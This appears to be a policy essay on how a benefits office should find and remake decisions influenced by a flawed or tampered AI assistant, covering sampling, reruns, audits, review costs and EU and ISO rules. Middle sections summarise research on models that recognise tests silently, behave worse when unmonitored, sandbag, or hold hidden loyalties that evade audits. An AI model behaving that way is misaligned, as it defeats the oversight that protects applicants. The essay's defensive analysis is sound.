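When officials review old decisions, intent matters mainly because a deliberate flaw may have caused errors beyond those already found. A contractor who wanted to harm particular applicants would have good reason to avoid a pattern as easy to search for as the misread payslips and to choose files that officials seldom check.

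A misaligned model might also behave worse where checks are weak. OpenAI warns that a model that behaves well only because it expects monitoring may misbehave where it expects none, such as where privacy concerns make logging less likely. A benefits office therefore has reason to look harder at claims handled by officials who rarely opened the documents.

### What a random sample can miss

Suppose the office made 10,000 decisions with the assistant's help, and tampering corrupted 100 of them. Staff reread 300 files chosen at random. Each file has a 99 percent chance of being sound, so the chance that all 300 are sound is about

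0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05.

The office would therefore have about a 5 percent chance of missing all the corrupted decisions, even if its staff recognised tampering whenever they saw it. If only 10 decisions were corrupted, the chance would rise to about 74 percent.

The contractor cannot improve those odds by choosing which files to corrupt, because a random sample is equally likely to include any file. The contractor can still choose which people to hurt, though. The 5 percent figure is the same whether the applicants in the 100 corrupted decisions each lost 3 euros or their home, and a clean sample does not show how serious the missed decisions are.

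The office can deal with this by sampling more heavily where a mistake would do the most harm. Suppose 500 of the 10,000 decisions could lead to someone losing their home and the other 9,500 are routine. The office still rereads 300 files, but takes 200 from the high-stakes group and 100 from the rest. The table shows the chance of missing all 10 corrupted decisions.

| Where the 10 corrupted decisions are | 300 files at random | 200 high-stakes and 100 routine files |
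|---|---|---|
| All in the high-stakes group | 74% | 0.6% |
| All in the routine group | 74% | 90% |

The heavier sampling almost guarantees that the office will find at least one corrupted high-stakes decision, but makes it less likely to find tampering among the routine ones. That tradeoff is reasonable if the stakes really differ, but it is also a reason to keep some routine files in the sample. To estimate the overall error rate, the office has to count each sampled high-stakes file as 2.5 files and each sampled routine file as 95, or the extra high-stakes files will distort the result. The FDA also bases some checks on risk. After wrongful acts, it may ask for new tests of drugs that are hard to make or have a narrow range of safe and effective doses.

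### Why a rerun may be misleading

Rerunning old files is useful only if the model behaves as it did with real claims. Many models can tell a test from real use. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models to classify records as one or the other. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. In each family of closed models, the newest scored highest.

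A model that recognises a test may not mention it. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) reports a UK AI Security Institute finding that Claude Opus 4.6 identified tests 45.5 percent of the time when asked afterwards, but raised the subject unprompted only 2.3 percent of the time. The figures for Opus 4.5 were 12.5 percent and 11 percent. So even if a model's output doesn't mention testing, the office can't assume that the model mistook a rerun for a real claim.

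Evidence is mixed on whether models behave differently when they recognise a test. In *Value Leakage* (2026), telling models that a prompt was part of a test reduced bias in almost all of them. In the robot-control tests of *SayDo* (2026), the model DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24 percent of episodes where its reasoning suggested it suspected a test, and in 39 percent of the others. But the researchers saw no systematic influence on outcomes, and *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a study in which reasoning models that mentioned being tested behaved much as usual. Recognising a test can also make behaviour worse, and *Models may behave worse when eval aware* argues that the effect depends on what the model thinks the test is for. A rerun could therefore make a tampered assistant look better or worse than it was.

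*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes an outside evaluator that declined to assess a frontier model's alignment because the model so often remarked that it was being tested.

An office with complete logs can give the same version of the model exactly the same input as before, so nothing in the input can reveal that this is a rerun. The input may reveal it if staff remove applicants' names, the system adds today's date or a search tool finds different documents. Rerunning the files on a "corrected" version carries another risk. If the hidden behaviour survived the correction, both versions will give the same wrong answer and the file will appear unaffected. Staff can avoid both problems by reading the original documents themselves.

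### What audits for hidden objectives have found

The office could also have experts examine the model itself. To test how well this works, researchers train a hidden behaviour into a model and ask auditors to find it. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that in a 2025 Anthropic study, three of four teams found the hidden objective. Later tests show this result does not hold for every kind of model.

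Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, gave a team of auditors five models, two of which deliberately did badly on some tests. After up to 160 hours of work, the auditors classified only one model correctly. They missed one of the two underperforming models and wrongly flagged all three sound ones. With up to 80 more hours and permission to train the models, they got two right, slightly worse than tossing a coin. The result is not a general error rate, because it comes from one team facing models that other researchers had designed to fool it. But wrongly flagging a sound model matters, because an office that acted on the mistake could reopen thousands of sound decisions.

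Sheshadri and colleagues tested an AI agent as an auditor on 56 models. With ordinary chat access, the agent found the hidden behaviour in 35.5 percent of attempts, and with the best extra tool in 58 percent. On the hardest group of models, the average was 22.2 percent. The scoring was generous, since the agent could make ten guesses and needed only one to be right. Every model had a hidden behaviour, so the figures do not measure how often the agent would report a hidden behaviour in a model that had none.

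Behaviour that appears only in narrow circumstances is even harder to find. Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, trained models to favour one politician under particular conditions and to act normally otherwise. Auditors who could only question the models found nothing when they didn't know which politician was favoured, even if they knew the conditions. When they knew the politician, the most successful method worked in 17 percent of attempts. Checking the training data revealed the planted examples, but a benefits office would need its supplier's help to do that.

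A newer method is to train a second model on the suspect model's ordinary answers and then question the copy, which may be worse at hiding the behaviour. Prasanna, Tay and Westover (2026) tested this in *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities*. An AI auditor that read three of the copy's answers identified at least the topic of the hidden behaviour 78 percent of the time, compared with 38 percent for the original models. The copies were much less revealing when the researchers built them from a different base model, so this method may also require the supplier's cooperation.

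Access to a model's internal workings also helps. In the lie-detection tests of *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026), detectors with access to one internal layer did slightly better on average with 100 transcripts than detectors without that access did with 3,000. An office that rents its assistant over the internet usually has no such access.

A clean audit is therefore weak evidence that an assistant is sound. An audit that finds a flaw is more useful, although it does not identify which decisions the flaw changed. If auditors discover that the assistant is biased against applicants who mention a certain charity, the office can search for those applicants' files, as it did for the payslips.

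### The same loss, whatever the cause

A refused applicant loses the same money whether the assistant misread a payslip by accident or a contractor rigged the assistant. If the office reopened tampered cases on slight suspicion but required strong proof of an accident, it would treat two people with identical losses differently because of something neither of them did. This is a good reason not to give victims of accidents a weaker remedy. It has less force against searching more widely after tampering, because how far to search depends on where other errors might be.

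Intent is also hard to define for a model. Prasanna and colleagues distinguish models that are in some sense aware of their hidden behaviour from models with a hidden trigger, which may not be aware of it. They admit that this awareness is difficult to define precisely. SEC staff note that auditors often struggle to tell deliberate misstatements from accidental ones, even when people made them. An applicant should not have to wait for a remedy until someone determines what the assistant intended.

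Much of the practical advice does not depend on intent. Sampling by stakes makes sense whenever serious errors may be concentrated in a few files, which can happen by accident. For example, an assistant that garbles very long files may do the most harm to applicants with complicated medical histories. A rerun can also mislead without any deception. If the assistant cuts documents short only when its servers are busy, a rerun on a quiet Sunday may not reveal the problem. And if a vandal deliberately changed digits at random, an ordinary random sample would still measure the damage well.

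Deterrence and the *Glossip* rule on the burden of proof do depend on what people knew or intended. An office that concealed a flaw, or kept using an assistant it knew was faulty, has a weak claim to the benefit of the doubt. If a model became misaligned without anyone's knowledge, there may be nobody to deter, but the office still has to find out how far the errors spread.

A deliberate flaw can raise doubts about a case that looked settled. The payslip error did not affect the decision to refuse Carla, because that decision depended on her address. But if a contractor had rigged the assistant, the office would first have to check where the official got the address. If the address came from the assistant, someone would need to confirm it from an independent record. The same checks would be needed if the flaw were an accident whose cause nobody had found.

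## Which decisions should be reopened, and what should happen to them?

Once the benefits office knows what its assistant's flaw could have done, it has to choose which files to reopen and then decide what to do with each one. The first step requires much less evidence than the second. If the office demands proof that the flaw changed a refusal before it reopens the file, applicants have to prove something that only a review could reveal.

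The US Food and Drug Administration's own laboratories treat reviewing a reported result and correcting it as separate steps. Under the FDA's *Control of Nonconforming Work* (2019), doubt about a reported result is enough for the laboratory to investigate, notify the customer and, if possible, repeat the analysis. The laboratory sends a corrected report only if the first one proves to be wrong.

### When is a review worth its cost?

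A review is worth its cost if the chance that it would change the result, p, times the loss from leaving a wrong result in place, L, is more than the cost of the review, C:

p × L > C.

The break-even chance is therefore C/L. Suppose a review costs 200 euros in staff time, and a wrongly refused applicant loses 500 euros a month for a year, or 6,000 euros. The break-even chance is 200/6,000, or 3.3 percent.

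Comparing a faulty server with a sound one gave a two-thirds chance that the flaw had caused a typical refusal, and a one-fifth chance if an experienced official had signed it. If reviews would correct every refusal the flaw caused, each review would save the applicant 4,000 euros on average in the first group and 1,200 in the second. Both amounts are far more than 200 euros, so the office should reopen both groups, although the flaw probably didn't cause most of the experienced officials' refusals.

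The threshold for review is much lower than the one in the doubling test from injury cases. If staff refuse 20 percent of claims when the output is sound, the doubling test requires a refusal rate above 40 percent with the flaw, but a rate of about 20.7 percent is enough to justify a review. The office would need tens of thousands of claims to detect a rise that small reliably, so a statistical test that finds no effect is a poor reason not to reopen the decisions.

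The chance that a review changes the result differs slightly from the chance that the flaw caused the refusal. If there is a 20 percent chance that the flaw caused the refusal, and reviewers miss one mistake in five, the chance that the review changes the result falls to 16 percent. But reviewers may also find mistakes that had nothing to do with the assistant, which makes the review more valuable.

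#### Sorting the files first

The rule can mislead when applied to a large, mixed group of files. In the earlier sampling example, the office estimated that 200 of its 20,000 affected decisions, or 1 percent, were wrongful refusals. Even the upper end of the estimate, 500, is only 2.5 percent, so reviewing every file would fail the test.

But suppose 1,000 of the files are refusals with the troublesome kind of payslip, and they contain 180 of the 200 wrongful refusals. The chance of a wrongful refusal in this group is 18 percent, so the office should review all of them. Among the other 19,000 files the chance is about 0.1 percent, which is far too low to justify a 200-euro review but high enough to justify a cheaper check. If the office can rerun a file through corrected software for 1 euro, the break-even chance for a rerun is about 0.02 percent. It can rerun all 19,000 and fully review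 any refusal where the new figure differs enough to matter.

#### What the rule leaves out

The loss in the formula has to be the applicant's, because an office that considered only its own budget would count a wrongful refusal as a saving and never reopen one. The formula still gives 200 euros of staff time the same weight as 200 euros of an applicant's rent, though most people would say the rent matters more.

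The rule also does not account for dignity. Suppose the flaw cost an applicant 50 euros, but the letter also accused them of hiding income. Under the rule, the accusation would stay on file because a review costs more than 50 euros. The office could at least withdraw the accusation, which may not require a full review.

Other applicants may have to wait longer while staff review old files. If each review takes four hours, the 480 refusals from the faulty server would take 1,920 hours, more than a year's work for one official. The office should include the harm from that delay in C, or hire temporary reviewers so that the burden doesn't fall on people still waiting for a decision.

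Finally, people make plans around decisions they believe are settled. This is a strong reason to leave a grant alone but a weak reason to leave a refusal alone, since few people benefit from knowing they will get nothing. Some applicants who were refused may still not want to go through their finances with an official again, and the office can let them decline a new review.

### How sure must the office be before it changes the result?

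Once an official has reviewed a file and read the payslip, they can usually be almost certain whether the decision was wrong. The office should then correct any mistake, whatever caused it. An applicant who qualified has the same entitlement whether the assistant misled the first official or that official misunderstood the rules. Asking what the first official would have decided if the assistant's output had been sound helps the office choose which files to review, but is often unnecessary once someone has read them.

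A harder case is one in which the payslip is missing and the employer has closed. Here the office has to weigh two possible mistakes. It should change the decision if the chance that it is wrong exceeds

harm of a wrong change ÷ (harm of a wrong change + harm of wrongly leaving it).

If the two mistakes are equally bad, the threshold is one half. If the office thinks that denying money to someone who is entitled to it is twice as bad as paying someone who is not, it should replace a refusal with a grant once the chance that the refusal was wrong passes one third. For an existing grant, the office might consider wrongly stopping the payments three times as bad as wrongly continuing them, because the recipient has rent to pay. It should then stop them only if the chance that the grant was a mistake is greater than three quarters.

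These weights are value judgements, and another office could reasonably choose different ones. But both thresholds are far above 3.3 percent under any plausible weights. The office should record its weights in advance, as auditors do with their limits.

The evidence threshold doesn't apply in the same way if nobody really made the original decision. The official who refused Ana's claim signed without opening a document, even though her income was in fact above the limit. A new official should consider the claim properly and, if her income is too high, refuse it again with the right figure in the letter. This answers the complaint about delegation without giving Ana a benefit she isn't entitled to.

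### Do existing duties require offices to remake decisions?

Laboratories and manufacturers already have duties to review past work when they find a fault. *L11 Non-conformance management*, a lecture from the International Atomic Energy Agency, quotes the relevant clause of ISO/IEC 17025, the international standard for testing laboratories. When work fails to meet requirements, the laboratory must assess how significant the fault is, including its impact on previous results, and decide whether the work is acceptable. "Where necessary", it must notify the customer and recall the work. Faults that could trigger these duties include wrong calibration data and results from an incorrect algorithm, so the comparison with a flawed assistant is fairly close.

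The FDA laboratory procedure applies the same clause. It lets staff rework the product, repeat the test or declare the data unusable. They can also accept the work as it is, but only with a disclaimer that specifies which requirements it did not meet.

ISO 13485 sets a similar duty for makers of medical devices. A manufacturer that finds its measuring equipment was out of tolerance must assess and record whether earlier measurements were valid, and take appropriate action on any affected product, according to the medical device audit guide published by the FDA. The standard has been part of US device regulation since 2 February 2026, according to FDA's *Quality and Compliance (Medical Devices)* (2026).

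Both standards require an organisation to review its past work without waiting for a complaint. But they cover the laboratory's results and the manufacturer's products, and they do not require a hospital to reconsider what it did with a wrong result. In a benefits office, the equivalent would be to correct the assistant's income figures and tell the officials who used them, but leave the applicants' refusals in place.

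The EU AI Act does even less about past decisions. Under the European Commission's text of *Article 20*, a provider that has reason to think its high-risk system breaks the rules must immediately correct, withdraw, disable or recall it, as appropriate, and inform distributors and, where applicable, the organisations that use it. If the system presents certain serious risks, the provider must also investigate the causes and tell the authorities. The article does not require anyone to identify the decisions the system influenced or to make them again.

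Organisations that use a high-risk system have separate duties under the European Commission's *Article 26*. They must keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months, and suspend the system if they have reason to think it presents such a risk. They must also tell people when certain high-risk systems help to make decisions about them, but the article does not require organisations to tell those people later that the system was faulty.

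The minimum retention period for logs is short for reviewing past decisions. The benefits office found its flaw after six months, so if it deletes each log on the first permitted day, it will start losing the earliest ones just as the review begins. An office that suspects a flaw should therefore first stop all routine deletion, subject to data protection law.

None of these duties applies yet. An amending law, the AI Omnibus, came into force on 27 July 2026 and postponed most of the rules for high-risk systems, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. Article 20 will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, and from 2 August 2028 to systems covered by Annex I, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 20*. The delay also affects Article 86, which gives people a right to an explanation of some decisions based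 on high-risk systems. A Council of the EU document on the proposed delay notes that no system counts as high-risk until the classification rules apply.

So none of these rules requires an office to remake past decisions. The law that governs its benefits may still require it to, and an office usually has the power to correct its own mistakes even when it has no duty to.

### Who should bear the burden when the logs are missing?

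In *Presumptions of AI Malfunction* (2025), Hiller and Sewell propose that US courts presume a malfunction when someone uses an opaque, advanced AI system to make consequential decisions about individuals. The developer or vendor could rebut the presumption. Their main reason is that the people best able to explain the system should have to do so. They add that the Supreme Court has long used presumptions to reflect common sense and probability, and to rule fairly on facts that nobody can establish. They develop the idea for discrimination claims and apply it to a current employment case, so using it for a benefits office's lost logs extends it to a new setting.

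Criminal courts in England and Wales start from the opposite presumption, that a computer was operating correctly unless there is evidence to the contrary, as the UK government's *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025) explains. In its response, the research project Probable Futures argues for shifting the burden of proof because sub-postmasters could not disprove the Horizon figures. The government worries that cases could take longer if prosecutors had to prove that every device worked, according to National Technology News' *UK government to examine the presumption that computer evidence is always correct*.

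That is a reasonable objection to presuming a malfunction in every computer, including one that merely stored a text message, but it is much weaker once someone has found a flaw. EWI's *Call for evidence use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* explains that even under the English rule, evidence that the software may have been faulty shifts the burden to whoever relies on its output. The two presumptions therefore differ in effect mainly before anyone finds a problem. Once the benefits office admits that its assistant misread payslips, it would have to show under either presumption that a disputed figure was right.

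The American proposal has other weaknesses. Almost every large language model is opaque, so the presumption could cover a system with an excellent record. A refused benefits claim is also poor evidence of a malfunction, unlike a self-driving car's collision, because a benefits office is supposed to refuse some claims. UIC Law Library's *AI as a Product* reports that some in the technology industry object to a different proposal, the AI LEAD Act, on the grounds that stricter liability for AI would stifle innovation and deter start-ups. That objection concerns lawsuits against developers, so it gives a public office little reason not to reread its own refusals.

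A presumption that the organisation cannot rebut works like an automatic penalty. If the office lawfully deleted its logs before anyone suspected a flaw, it may have no way to show what the assistant displayed. How unfair this is depends on how the presumption is used. In the earlier example with lost logs, staff refused 640 claims, and the flaw caused 320 of the refusals (assuming that it never helped anyone). Presuming a wrong output in all 640 and reopening them would cost 128,000 euros and could recover up to 1.92 million for applicants. But if the office used the same presumption to grant all 640 claims without reading the files, half of the grants would be wrong. It should therefore use the presumption freely to reopen files but much more cautiously to decide them.

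#### A wrong output and a changed decision

Even if the office presumes that an output was wrong, it must still consider whether that output changed the decision. The EU's product liability law, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), treats these points separately. A court must presume that a product was defective if the claimant has made a plausible case and the defendant fails to disclose relevant evidence. It must also presume that a defect caused the damage if the damage is of a kind typical of that defect. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the court must presume defectiveness, causation or both, provided the claimant shows that what is to be presumed is likely. The defendant can rebut any of these presumptions.

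Ben's and Carla's cases show why the second presumption needs its own conditions. Ben was refused because of his income, which is the kind of refusal an inflated income figure typically causes, so the office should presume that the flaw caused it. Carla was refused because of an address, which is not typical of that flaw, so she would need other evidence, such as a sign that the address also came from the assistant.

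The directive is only a model here. It covers death, injury, damage to property and loss of data, so a refused benefit falls outside it. It applies to products that reach the market or enter service after 8 December 2026. Its main defendants are manufacturers, so an office that bought its assistant would not normally be a defendant. The office could still use its contract to require the supplier to keep old versions of the assistant and hand over records. If the supplier refuses, the office should bear the consequences, because the applicant had no say in the contract.

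### Mistaken grants

Correcting a refusal helps the applicant, but correcting a grant takes something away from them. Suppose a second flaw in the assistant made it read a week's pay as a month's. David earns 700 euros a week, or about 3,000 a month. The assistant reported 700 a month, so the official granted him 500 euros a month. David had sent the right payslip and had no reason to doubt the letter. He moved to a larger flat and has now received 3,000 euros over six months.

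The office can end David's payments after reasonable notice without asking for the 3,000 euros back. Ending future payments applies the income limit, while recovering past ones would make David pay for the office's mistake when he has probably spent the money. The argument for letting him keep the money is weaker if he noticed the error and kept quiet, and weaker still if he sent a false payslip.

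Article 48 of the Bavarian procedure statute makes a similar distinction. An authority may withdraw an unlawful decision that burdened someone even after the deadline for challenging it has passed, but it may not withdraw an unlawful award of money if the recipient relied on it and that reliance deserves protection. It normally does if the recipient has spent the money. Recipients lose the protection if they obtained the award by deceit or by giving false information on an important point, or if they knew it was unlawful.

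David keeps 3,000 euros that other people with the same income never received. A critic could object to this, but letting him keep the money allows people to trust official letters. If the office tried to recover it, it would also have to prove each debt from the original documents, or it would repeat the Robodebt scheme's mistake of making recipients disprove their debts.

If logs are missing and the office cannot tell what the assistant displayed, that is a reason to reopen a refusal but not to stop a grant. The office bears the burden of proof in both cases.

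Some decisions benefit one person at another's expense. If a flawed assistant ranks pupils for the last place at a school, the wrongly rejected child can get that place only if the admitted child loses it. The admitted child may have attended for months before anyone finds the error. The school should add a place if it can, or offer the rejected child the next one. If it can do neither, it has to compare what one child would lose by leaving with what the other would gain by getting in. The admitted child's loss may be greater, because they already have friends and teachers there.

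### Notice, deadlines and the new decision

Under ISO/IEC 17025, a laboratory notifies its customer. The "customer" of a benefits assistant is the official who used the figure, so an office that copied the rule literally would inform only its own staff. The office should instead write to every refused applicant whose file it reopens, state the income figure the assistant gave, and explain how to correct it. It should review each file even if the applicant doesn't reply, since hardly any of the Massachusetts defendants acted on their letters. It should also contact applicants who withdrew after hearing the wrong figure.

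Grant recipients need more careful treatment. A letter announcing that thousands of awards are "under review" would frighten many people whose awards are sound. The office can check the documents first and write only to those whose grants look mistaken, while payments continue.

Ordinary appeal deadlines suit people who already know enough to complain. An applicant with a month to appeal would have missed the deadline long before the office discovered its flaw. The EU product liability directive has a fairer starting point. Its three-year period begins when the injured person knew, or should have known, about the damage, the defect and who was responsible, though claims normally expire after ten years. An office could start a new appeal period on the day it sends an adequate notice. For mistaken grants, a short deadline for the office to withdraw them is more appropriate. The Bavarian statute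 generally gives an authority one year to withdraw an award after it learns of the facts that justify doing so.

If staff can't review all the files at once, the office should start where delay would do the most harm. An applicant who faces eviction should come before one with a larger claim and savings to live on, even if the flaw is less likely to have affected the decision on the first applicant's case.

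#### Who decides again, and with what

ISO/IEC 17025 requires someone who was not involved in the original work to decide, or to review and approve, the outcome of a complaint. The office should follow that rule and hide the first result from the new official where possible. It must also give that official enough time, because someone with only five minutes for each file will probably rely on the old summary and uphold the refusal.

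The new official should form a view from the original documents before seeing any AI output. The corrected assistant can then serve as a check. If its figure differs from the official's, someone should look at the payslip again. Using the assistant first would be faster, but the review would then depend on the repair having worked. ISO/IEC 17025 also requires a laboratory to define who may authorise work to resume after a fault. An office could similarly name a person to authorise the assistant's return, preferably someone who did not choose it, so that it is not brought back just because staff are busy.

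The official has to judge the facts as they were at the time. If Ben earned too little in March but found a better job in September, he should get the payments for March to August, even though he would not qualify today. If the review shows that an applicant was ineligible for a new reason, such as undeclared savings, the official should let the applicant respond before refusing again. If someone received a partial award, the office could promise that the review will not reduce it unless there was fraud. Massachusetts similarly assured defendants that they would not face heavier charges, because people may avoid a review that could leave them worse off.

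### Comparing the borrowed rules

Courts, drug regulators and auditors each deal with part of the office's problem. The table compares their usual approaches, which have exceptions.

| | Courts | Drug regulators | Auditors |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Unit judged** | One verdict, award or official decision | One conclusion about a medicine, based on data from many patients | A company's accounts as a whole |
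| **Threshold** | From any reasonable doubt that the error was harmless (*Chapman*) to a reasonable probability of a different result (*Strickland*), with no proof of effect for structural errors | Whether the benefits still outweigh the risks after allowing for the flaw | Whether errors, alone or together, could reasonably influence readers' decisions, often starting from 5 percent of profit |
| **Burden of proof** | On the prosecution, the defendant or the person challenging an agency, depending on the error | Mainly on the company, which has to supply reliable data | On the company to support its figures, and on the auditor to gather enough evidence |
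| **Remedy** | A new trial or decision, or sometimes a correction while the old decision stays in force | New analysis, suspension or withdrawal of approval | Corrected or restated accounts, or a warning to readers |
| **Misfit with AI-assisted decisions** | Courts usually wait for a challenge, but applicants may not know about the flaw | The overall conclusion can be sound although the flaw harmed some individuals | The total can be nearly right although the office wrongly refused many people |
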